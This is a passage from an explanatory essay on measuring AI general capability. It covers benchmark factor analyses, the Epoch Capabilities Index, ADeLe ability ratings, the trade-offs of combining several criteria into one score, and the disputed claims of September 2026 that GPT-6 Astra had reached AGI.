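Most later analyses have found one large factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looked at benchmarks created since 2023. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the factor over time. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used the WILD dataset. The earlier *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) tested models in Danish.

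| Analysis | Data | Share of the first dimension | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Danoliteracy* | 8 Danish tests | 75% | None |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | About 50% | One, borderline |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% | None |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% | None |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | WILD | Almost 70% | Up to two |

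Researchers usually decide how many dimensions are real by comparing them with those they get from random data of the same size. Epoch AI's second dimension barely passes this test. It combines strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

The first dimension's share depends heavily on which models are in the table. Old models do badly at everything and new ones do well at everything, so almost any two tests will correlate if the table includes both. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first dimension's share dropped from 90% to 77%, which is still far above the human figure. But the five tests covered a narrow range, with two in mathematics and one each in coding, science and general knowledge.

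Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up as models specialize. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm this. Their scores can vary in at most three dimensions, so the largest dimension would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. When Krakauer added the newer models to the older ones, the general factor still explained more than 90% of the variance.

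Krakauer's other evidence for specialization comes from the correlations between tests after removing the general factor. Seven of the ten are negative, and the average is −0.24. Most of this results from the calculation itself. Because the five tests contribute almost equally to the general factor, what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above expectation on one test has to be below it on another. That alone would produce an average of about −0.25. The correlations that stay positive are more informative, because hard mathematics still correlates with hard science, and school arithmetic with coding, which suggests at least two abilities beneath the general one.

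### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes a single dimension from the start, so that Epoch AI can compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

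A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 2.5 should score 73% and one with a capability of 1.5 should score 27%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, they should score 27% and 5%. A computer finds the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (α) that together best reproduce all the known scores. This can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, provided that enough models in between link their benchmarks.

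Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's published index has since grown to 41 benchmarks. Its scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

A single number reproduces the scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the differences between models on average. It also explained 85% of the differences in METR's time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale.

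The loss is greatest for models with an uneven profile. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Leading general models are uneven too. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general ECI with versions that use only software or only mathematics benchmarks. Most generations scored higher on the software version than on the general ECI and lower on the mathematics version, although the gap in mathematics had nearly closed by Claude Opus 4.7.

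These subject versions can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Faster progress in one subject would be good evidence of separate abilities, but the scaling would hide it.

The index has the problem of weights too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the models hadn't changed. A subject with many benchmarks therefore has more influence than one with few. For example, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a cybersecurity version.

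An ECI value does not show how close a model is to human ability, because Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how AI models do on it. A task that is trivial for people can therefore count as very hard. The distances on the scale also depend on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them with IQ points, where the step from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

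### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Researchers can define abilities in advance instead of extracting them from a table of scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a set of 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. The amount of work matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one.

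Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. In one classic question, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applies the written rules for each scale, and people check a sample of its ratings. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way, then estimated 15 models' abilities from how their success fell as each demand rose.

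In their simplest example, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is at level 2 and the task requires level 4. Comparing averages would suggest that it should succeed, since its average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

To predict whether a system would answer a question correctly, the ADeLe Team (2026) trained a separate statistical model on each system's past results and the 18 demand ratings. The team tested these models on tasks that were absent from the training data. Given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the statistical model for GPT-4o gave the first a higher chance of success 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures for the other 14 systems ranged from 73% to 84%. These predictions were more accurate than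 predictions based only on the text of the questions, especially on new tasks.

The profiles also changed unevenly. Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds. One general ability wouldn't explain why increasing a model's size and training it to reason improve different abilities.

ADeLe's success at prediction doesn't prove that its 18 abilities are the right ones. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of categories matters little as long as researchers build predictive models on top of them. The published profiles stop at OpenAI's o1 and models of its generation, so they don't cover GPT-6 Astra. Still, ratings of this kind have a big advantage over ECI for judging AGI, because a task's rating doesn't change when better models come out and researchers could use the same scales for people.

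### Why scores rise together

A general factor shows that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others, but it doesn't show why. One possible reason is that developers train on similar mixtures of text, so doubling the amount of training adds mathematics, code and history at the same time. This explanation fits the link Ruan and colleagues found between compute and all three of their dimensions.

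Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, distinguishes a "deep" explanation from a "contingent" one. In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers have the money to work on each one. Both explanations would produce much the same table. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect.

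A better test is to train a model on one thing and see what else changes. The experiments on transfer did this, and their results support a mixture of the two explanations. Practice at logic puzzles helped a lot with mathematics, but practice at mathematics helped much less with logic. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, training a model to imitate mathematics solutions made it much better at mathematics but much worse at tasks that need little reasoning, even though scores on such tests are positively correlated across hundreds of models.

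Psychologists have argued about the same gap between populations and individuals since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose each model has 100 small skills that vary independently, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first dimension explains about 64% of the variance, close to Ilić and Gignac's figure, even though none of the skills is general.

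Defenders of the general factor can reply that a summary may be useful whatever causes it. Krakauer notes that the human general factor predicts school results and job performance, even though psychologists still disagree about what it is. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between AI benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 within a category, so the factor in AI does not come only from testing one subject repeatedly. These are good reasons to use a general factor for rough comparisons between models, but weaker reasons to expect it to hold for a kind of task that is missing from the table.

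### Abilities missing from the table

Factor analysis can only find abilities on which the models differ. As the ADeLe Team points out, if every model in a generation has an ability, or every model lacks it, it causes no variance and no factor appears. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. In a table made up of such models, that column would be all zeros and correlate with nothing, so the analysis would not reveal that the models lacked something every healthy adult has, even though such gaps are the most important results for a comparison with people.

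Many of the tests also measure much the same thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its 75% factor partly as evidence of this, and proposes new tests of more basic abilities. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. They call their factor "artificial general ability" instead of intelligence, partly because of these gaps and partly because the scores may reflect what models have learned more than how well they handle new problems.

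The ADeLe Team also compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with those their questions actually measure. Nine of the benchmarks measured none of the abilities they were supposed to.

These tables contain little information about transfer or reliability, because a benchmark score is normally an average from one round of testing, which measures neither. The little evidence available suggests that they would not simply follow the general factor. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, access to earlier work improved the final solutions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not those of Claude Opus 5, perhaps because the stronger model had less to gain. Testing this would require a table with columns for consistency and for gains from experience, and enough models of a similar age that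 the general rise in scores over time could not produce the correlations by itself.

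## Weighting the criteria and combining them into one score

Because the five criteria don't simply rise together, anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much each one counts. Consider two invented systems, scored from 0 to 1 on each criterion:

| Criterion | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Transfer | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Novelty | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Efficiency | 0.3 | 0.6 |
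| Reliability | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Which system ranks higher depends on how the scores are combined. With equal weights, B beats A by 0.64 to 0.62. If reliability counts double, A wins by 0.67 to 0.62. If the combined score is a system's lowest individual score, B wins by 0.5 to 0.3.

Statisticians who rank countries by innovation or quality of life have the same problem. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives detailed guidance on it, much of which applies directly to AI.

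### Units and scales

The criteria have no common unit. An evaluator might measure breadth as a number of abilities, transfer in weeks of practice saved, reliability as a percentage and efficiency in dollars. Even for one criterion, the choice of unit can decide the result. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than people in moves but far less efficient in dollars.

The evaluator then has to put these measurements on a common scale. The OECD lists nine methods. One widely used method gives the worst result in the group 0 and the best 1, so adding one extreme system changes the other systems' scores. Another replaces results with ranks, which discards the distances between systems. A third divides each result by a reference value, and for AGI the obvious reference is the human baseline. A score of 1 then means matching the human baseline, but the evaluator must also decide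 how to treat scores above 1. A system that does a job for a hundredth of what a person costs would get 100 for efficiency, and without a cap its other four scores would hardly matter.

The scale used for a criterion can also change the ranking. Suppose a task costs $30 when a person does it, $100 when A does it and $50 when B does it. Dividing the human cost by the system's cost gives the efficiency scores in the table, 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B. But AI costs vary so widely that an analyst could reasonably prefer a logarithmic scale, with 1 at $30 and 0 at $3,000. On that scale, A gets 0.74 for efficiency and B gets 0.89. With the same test results and equal weights, A now beats B by 0.71 to 0.70.

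### What a weight does

Weighting every ability equally is still a choice of weights, and its effect depends on how the evaluator groups the tests. Three of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery concern memory (working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval), so memory makes up 30% of the total. If they had treated memory as one ability and averaged its three scores, the battery would have eight equally weighted abilities, and GPT-5's total would be 65% instead of 57%.

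Analysts often try to avoid such double counting by giving less weight to measurements that correlate strongly. The OECD warns against doing this automatically. In one index of electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they may still measure different things. AI models' scores in mathematics and coding also correlate strongly but may measure different abilities. A strong correlation is a reason to examine what two tests contain and judge whether they measure the same ability.

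In a weighted average, the weights determine how much gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. With equal weights, a system can make up for losing 0.1 in reliability by gaining 0.1 in breadth. If reliability counts double, it has to gain 0.2. People usually think of a weight as a measure of importance, so somebody who says that reliability is "twice as important" as breadth has probably not thought about whether they would accept that trade.

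An average also assumes that a gain on one criterion always offsets the same loss on another, whatever the other scores are. The OECD gives a counterexample from ecology, where several acidifying pollutants together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Criteria for AI probably interact as well. Being able to attempt twenty more kinds of task adds little to the value of an agent that fails half the time at everything but a lot to the value of one that almost never fails, so no fixed weight for breadth can be right for both.

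### Who may set the weights

Existing theory does not determine the weights. In universal intelligence, they depend on the choice of reference machine. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from CHC theory, but they chose the weights themselves. They gave each ability 10% to prioritize breadth, and they accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

Another option is to calculate the weights from the data, for example with factor analysis. The OECD tries this on the Technology Achievement Index, which scores countries on eight indicators such as patents, internet use and schooling. The university indicator got a weight of 2% with one standard way of extracting the factors and 16% with another. Such weights reflect how scores vary together, not how much each ability contributes to intelligence. They would also ignore any ability that every model lacks.

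A more generous method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that make it look best, so no government can complain that the weights were unfair. Without further restrictions, though, the method gives A and B the same perfect score, because it can put all of A's weight on reliability and all of B's on efficiency. In the OECD's example, Finland, the United States and Sweden share first place. AI developers have a similar freedom when they choose which benchmarks to include in an announcement.

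A panel could set the weights instead. In one procedure, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators, and each indicator's average becomes its weight. The OECD considers this workable for up to ten or twelve indicators, but cautions that experts may give points to whatever they think needs urgent attention. A panel on AI might likewise give the most points to the criterion where current systems frustrate its members most.

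In another procedure, experts compare two indicators at a time, which takes ten comparisons for five criteria. The extra comparisons reveal contradictions, as when somebody ranks novelty above transfer, transfer above breadth, and breadth above novelty. When the OECD used weights from such comparisons for the technology index, South Korea came second, up from fifth with equal weights. The experts had given more than 20% each to technology exports and universities, where South Korea did well. Finland came first with every set of weights.

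People could also choose between whole profiles, such as A and B, and a statistician could infer their weights from many of these choices. This seems the best of the survey methods, because people have to make the same trade-offs that an average will apply. It needs a lot of respondents, and the result depends on who they are.

People's choice of weights will also depend on what they want the system for. An employer who accepts OpenAI's economic definition of AGI might give breadth and reliability 35% each and the other criteria 10% each. A would score 0.76 and B 0.62. A researcher who agrees with Chollet might give transfer, novelty and efficiency 30% each and the others 5% each. B would score 0.66 and A 0.48. Both people could accept every measurement in the table and still disagree about which system is closer to AGI.

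The OECD suggests that specialists should weight the indicators within their own field, but that ordinary voters should decide how much economic, social and environmental questions count relative to one another. A similar division would make sense here. Researchers who study reliability are well placed to decide how much a reworded instruction should count compared with a failed tool, but they have no special authority over how much reliability should count compared with novelty.

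### Fourati's objection to averaging

Whatever the weights, an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. The OECD compares two imaginary countries, one with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and one with 6 on all of them. Both average 6, although life in them would be very different. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives the first country 2.14 and the second 6. It also gives countries more incentive to improve low scores. Raising one of the first country's scores from 1 to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19%, compared with only 4% for the second country if it raises a score from 6 to 7.

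Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this idea to Hendrycks and colleagues' battery. He objects that their average score could make a system look general even if it completely lacked an essential ability. He argues that human abilities depend on one another. Poor working memory limits reasoning, for example, and very uneven abilities tend to go with impairment. In engineering, too, the weakest component can limit a whole machine.

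His measure uses the family of generalized means. For ten abilities with scores s₁ to s₁₀ between 0 and 1, the formula is:

score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far high scores can compensate for low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. For the two invented systems, lowering p from 1 to −1 reduces A's score from 0.62 to 0.52 but B's only from 0.64 to 0.63, because B's scores are more even.

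Fourati does not choose one value of p. He draws the curve of scores from p = −1 to p = 1 and takes its average height, which he calls the area-under-the-curve (AUC) score. These are his results in per cent:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
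| AUC score | 7 | 24 |

His average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total that Hendrycks and colleagues published. The average puts GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, but his measure puts it less than a quarter of the way there.

### How much depends on one zero

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are, and makes the harmonic mean impossible to calculate. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with a floor of 0.000001, which he describes as small enough not to affect the other scores. It affects the result a great deal. These are the scores for the published 57% profile, in which only long-term memory storage is zero, with three different floors:

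| Floor | Geometric mean | AUC score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 15% | 23% |
| 0.001 | 31% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |

The test results give no reason to choose one floor over another. The battery awards whole points, so the lowest score above zero for an ability is one point out of ten, or 0.1. A zero therefore means that the system missed the first pass mark, not that it has a millionth of a person's memory, which no test could measure.

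The tiny floor also makes the first point disproportionately valuable. If GPT-5 had earned one of the ten points for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 58% and its geometric mean from 15% to 49%. Two more points would have raised the geometric mean by only about 6 more percentage points. Fourati favors such jumps because they encourage developers to fix the worst weakness, but most of this one comes from the gap between 0.1 and the 0.000001 floor he chose.

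The range of p also affects the score. Fourati stops at −1 because the scores collapse at lower values. If he had averaged from 0 to 1 with the same floor, the published profile would have scored about 45%.

Fourati considers even 24% optimistic, because the ten ability scores are themselves averages. When he recalculates them with geometric means weighted like the original battery, GPT-5's reasoning drops from 70% to 19% and its hearing from 60% to 1.4%. This seems to count against his method more than against GPT-5. By the same calculation, a tone-deaf person with full marks for everything else would score 25% for hearing, since musical judgement is one of its five parts. Dividing the abilities more finely would produce more zeros and lower everybody's score.

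### The outside checks

Fourati offers two comparisons to show that the AUC score measures something real. The first is with ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. These scores are closer to 24% than to 58%, but the percentages measure different things. An ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of difficult puzzles a system solves, and the average person got 66%. An AUC score of 100% means full marks for all ten abilities. The similarity between the numbers is therefore not evidence for the AUC score.

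Frontier models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but their AUC scores need not have risen as far. With Fourati's floor, a system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth has an AUC score of only about 38%. A model with no lasting memory could therefore solve nearly all the puzzles and still have an AUC score below 40%.

The second comparison is with *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a set of 23 reasoning tasks. Fourati reports a score of about 6% for GPT-4, close to its AUC score of 7% and far from its average of 27%. But the 6% is the score of GPT-4o, a later model. It is also a harmonic mean, calculated after adding 1 to each task's percentage to handle zeros (*BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, 2025). The ordinary average of GPT-4o's 23 scores is 23%, close to the 27% that Fourati wanted to correct. The 6% and 7% agree because they were calculated with similar kinds of formula.

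*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* shows that the choice of mean can reverse a ranking of real models. DeepSeek R1 has an ordinary average of 35% across the 23 scores, and Gemini 2.0 Flash has 24%. By the adjusted harmonic mean, Gemini leads by 9.8% to 6.8%, because R1 scored zero on two tasks and 1.5% on a third. On this evidence, someone who needs a model for one kind of problem would probably prefer R1, but someone who can't predict the next problem has more reason to prefer Gemini.

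Fourati's basic objection still holds despite these problems. Hendrycks and colleagues raise it themselves with an imagined system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage. They compare it to a person with amnesia and say the total could be misleading. But the weakest part of a system doesn't limit everything it does. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics without any memory storage, because a mathematics problem fits within one conversation. A missing memory matters far more in a job that lasts for months. How much compensation to allow therefore depends on the work, and averaging over many values of p does not remove that decision.

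### Pass marks and weakest scores

If every criterion has a pass mark, a high score on one cannot make up for a failing score on another. Driving tests work this way, since excellent parking does not make up for running a red light. With a pass mark of 0.5 on every criterion, B passes and A fails on efficiency. At 0.6 both fail, and at 0.3 both pass.

Pass marks are easy to explain and suit definitions of AGI that require a system to match people in every area. Each criterion can have its own mark, such as a high one for reliability and a modest one for efficiency. An evaluator can also combine pass marks with an average by rejecting the systems that fail and ranking the rest by their average scores.

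When a system must reach a pass mark on every criterion, a small difference in one score can change the verdict. If the mark is 0.5, a score of 0.49 fails and 0.51 passes, though the difference may be noise. The risk of failing a system that is good enough also grows with the number of criteria. Suppose such a system has a 10% chance of failing each test by bad luck. If the errors are independent, it will pass all five tests only 59% of the time, and all ten tests of a longer battery only 35% of the time.

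Ranking systems by their weakest score needs no pass mark or weights. It gives developers a strong reason to fix the worst problem, but no credit for improving anything else. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, have the same weakest score because both got zero for memory storage. This rule also relies heavily on the scales being comparable. Switching to the logarithmic cost scale raises A's efficiency score from 0.3 to 0.74, so its weakest score becomes 0.5 and it ties with B.

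### Ranking only the clear cases

The most cautious rule ranks one system above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. By this rule, GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4, because it scored higher on seven of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities and the same on the other three. People who disagree about weights can still agree on this comparison, since no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The rule also doesn't need a common scale, because it never compares a memory score with a mathematics score.

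However, the rule often leaves systems unranked, as it does with A and B, because A is ahead on two criteria and B on three. If scores on the criteria were independent, the rule would rank only one pair of systems in 16 with five criteria, and one in 512 with ten. Real scores tend to rise together, so it will rank more pairs than that, especially when one model is much newer. It is least useful for rival models of the same generation, which people most want to compare.

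### Criteria as voters

Instead of adding up scores, an evaluator could count each criterion as one vote for the system that does better on it. B then beats A by three votes to two. Voting avoids the problem of combining units such as dollars and percentages, because it uses only the rankings. But economists and mathematicians have studied voting for more than two centuries and have found problems that also apply to AI.

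In Zhang and Hardt (2024), *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, tasks are the voters and models are the candidates. The central result is a version of the theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. With three or more models, no method that uses only rankings can always meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
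- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- No single task decides every comparison.

Many popular benchmarks break the third condition because they rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. B leads A by three wins to two. Suppose a system C joins them with scores of 0.8 for breadth, 0.4 for transfer, 0.4 for novelty, 0.2 for efficiency and 0.6 for reliability. A beats C on all five criteria and reaches seven wins, while B beats C on only three and reaches six. A now leads B, although their own scores have not changed.

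Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such reversals in real results. They ranked models on 57 exam subjects by accuracy, response time and response length. In 44 of the subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others. On world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until a version of Llama 2 was added, although that version was less accurate than every model already in the ranking.

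Comparing two models at a time avoids this but can produce a circle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, accuracy and answer length. Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length, so none of the three beat both of the others. Gordienko and colleagues could find a circle in 51 of the 57 subjects by choosing suitable models and measures.

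Those figures count subjects where at least one circle exists, so they make the problem look more common than it is. Across all the combinations of models, measures and subjects that the researchers tested, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. Arrow's theorem allows for every possible set of rankings, but real ones are more orderly. In one orderly pattern, the models can be arranged in a line, for instance from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. If the number of measures is also odd, majority voting can't produce a circle.

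Rankings become less consistent as the measures become more different. The ranking was consistent every time with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Five criteria that distinguish between systems in different ways are more like the second case.

When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues advise checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, they take the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it, and publish that group as a shortlist. On 80 datasets from another collection, voting gave a full ranking for 40, a clear winner for 21, a shortlist for 18 and nothing useful for one.

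Voting has a more basic weakness: it ignores how much better one system is than another. In the formal logic example, GPT-4's accuracy was 0.65 and GPT-3.5's was 0.40, while their average answers were 1.17 and 1 bytes long. Each difference counted as one vote, although the difference in accuracy was large and the difference in length was trivial. Arrow's theorem does not apply to methods that use the size of the differences, such as averages, but those methods bring back all the problems of scaling.

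### Testing how fragile a ranking is

Every way of combining the criteria into one score involves debatable choices, so the OECD recommends repeating the calculation with other reasonable choices and publishing the range of results. An analyst can leave out one indicator at a time, allow for errors in the data, and change the scale, the weights and the combining rule.

B's lead over A is sensitive to the choice of weights. If the other four criteria share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B once reliability has more than about 24% of the weight, compared with 20% under equal weighting. Leaving out transfer, novelty or efficiency also puts A ahead. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, A wins with 41% of them and B with 59%. Requiring at least 10% for each criterion reduces A's share to 35%. B's lead is also small relative to measurement error. If each score has an independent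 standard error of 0.05, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.03, while B's lead is only 0.02, so a report should call the two systems tied.

Zhang and Hardt tested existing benchmarks more harshly, by searching for the changes that would disturb the ranking of models most. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order, which has much the same effect as giving the task less weight. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they added weaker models.

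The more the model rankings differed between tasks, the less stable the overall ranking was. The correlation between these differences and instability was 0.96 on one measure and 0.77 on another for benchmarks that average scores, and 0.61 and 0.50 for those that use win rates. The instability is a worst case, so ordinary changes would affect the rankings less, and the correlations include two artificial benchmarks at the extremes. The pattern is still a problem for judging AGI on several criteria, because five criteria are worth measuring when they can rank systems differently, and those same differences make a combined score unstable.

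### Publishing the profile

An evaluator can also publish the five scores without a total. Hendrycks and colleagues give a total for convenience but recommend always reporting the profile of separate scores with it. With a profile, an employer and a researcher can apply their own weights to the same measurements, and both can see a zero for memory that a total can hide.

The usual argument for a single score is that people can't take in many numbers at once. Mazziotta (2024), in a talk on composite indices, says the human eye can take in at most three dimensions. If evaluators don't provide a total, journalists and investors may well make up their own less carefully. But people can manage a profile of five scores, and a profile of ten fits in a small table.

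Even without a total, somebody still has to decide whether to measure efficiency in dollars or moves, and whether $100 scores 0.3 or 0.74. Analysts often draw profiles as spider diagrams, with one spoke for each criterion and a line joining the scores. These can mislead because readers tend to judge the area inside the line, and changing only the order of the spokes can make A's area almost a fifth larger. A plain table avoids this, and if it also gives the raw results in their original units, readers can redo the scaling themselves.

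## Whether any profile could certify AGI

Readers of a published profile still have to decide whether the scores are good enough to count as AGI. In September 2026, two of the best-known AI executives announced, without citing a profile, that AGI had arrived or virtually arrived. In the dispute that followed, people raised most of the arguments about whether test results could ever show that AGI has been achieved.

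### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold.

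Three days after Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia made the chips behind Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make the claim false. A stronger reason for doubt is that he had already claimed AGI in March, months before Astra came out, using a definition that involved a billion-dollar company (Fortune, 2026).

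The AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, but Brockman did give reasons. His main one was that Astra can operate a screen, keyboard and mouse much as a person does, whereas earlier models could work only with software that had a special connection for them. He also considered it a detail whether a system remembers things in its weights or in a file of notes, so long as it learns from its user and adapts. On that view, a zero for memory storage, which GPT-5 got, might no longer count against a system that keeps good notes.

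Huxiu's Chinese article *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) describes more evidence in Astra's favour. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor with early access, found that Astra could work on one project for days. It built him a walk-through Library of Alexandria with readable scrolls and rival theories of how the library was destroyed. In one demonstration, OpenAI asked for a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The previous model delivered a finished site after 13 minutes, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. Huxiu cautions that almost all such examples come from people with early access or ties to OpenAI.

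The AGI Society checked Astra against the tests researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to robotics and driving. It found evidence on several of the proposed dimensions, but nobody had tested Astra on others. For the imitation game, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain, it had only results from earlier GPT models.

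When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained that position after Astra's near-perfect result. It called Astra a "step-function change" but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither.

Other experts disagreed with Brockman and with one another. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doubts the claim because AGI has no definition stable enough to judge it by. Strictly, that is a reason to withhold judgement rather than to reject the claim. Musser reports that Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, found that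 Astra did only things he could do himself, but faster. Agüera y Arcas, on the other hand, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but already general.

Even OpenAI's leaders differed. Huxiu reports that about a week before the briefing, Sam Altman said the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of the year, while its chief research officer put progress at 80%. Astra also didn't stand out on every composite score. Artificial Analysis, a testing company quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, gave Astra 61 points on its general index at launch, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its broad ability would have to explain why Fable 5.1 didn't qualify first.

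### The argument that AGI was already here

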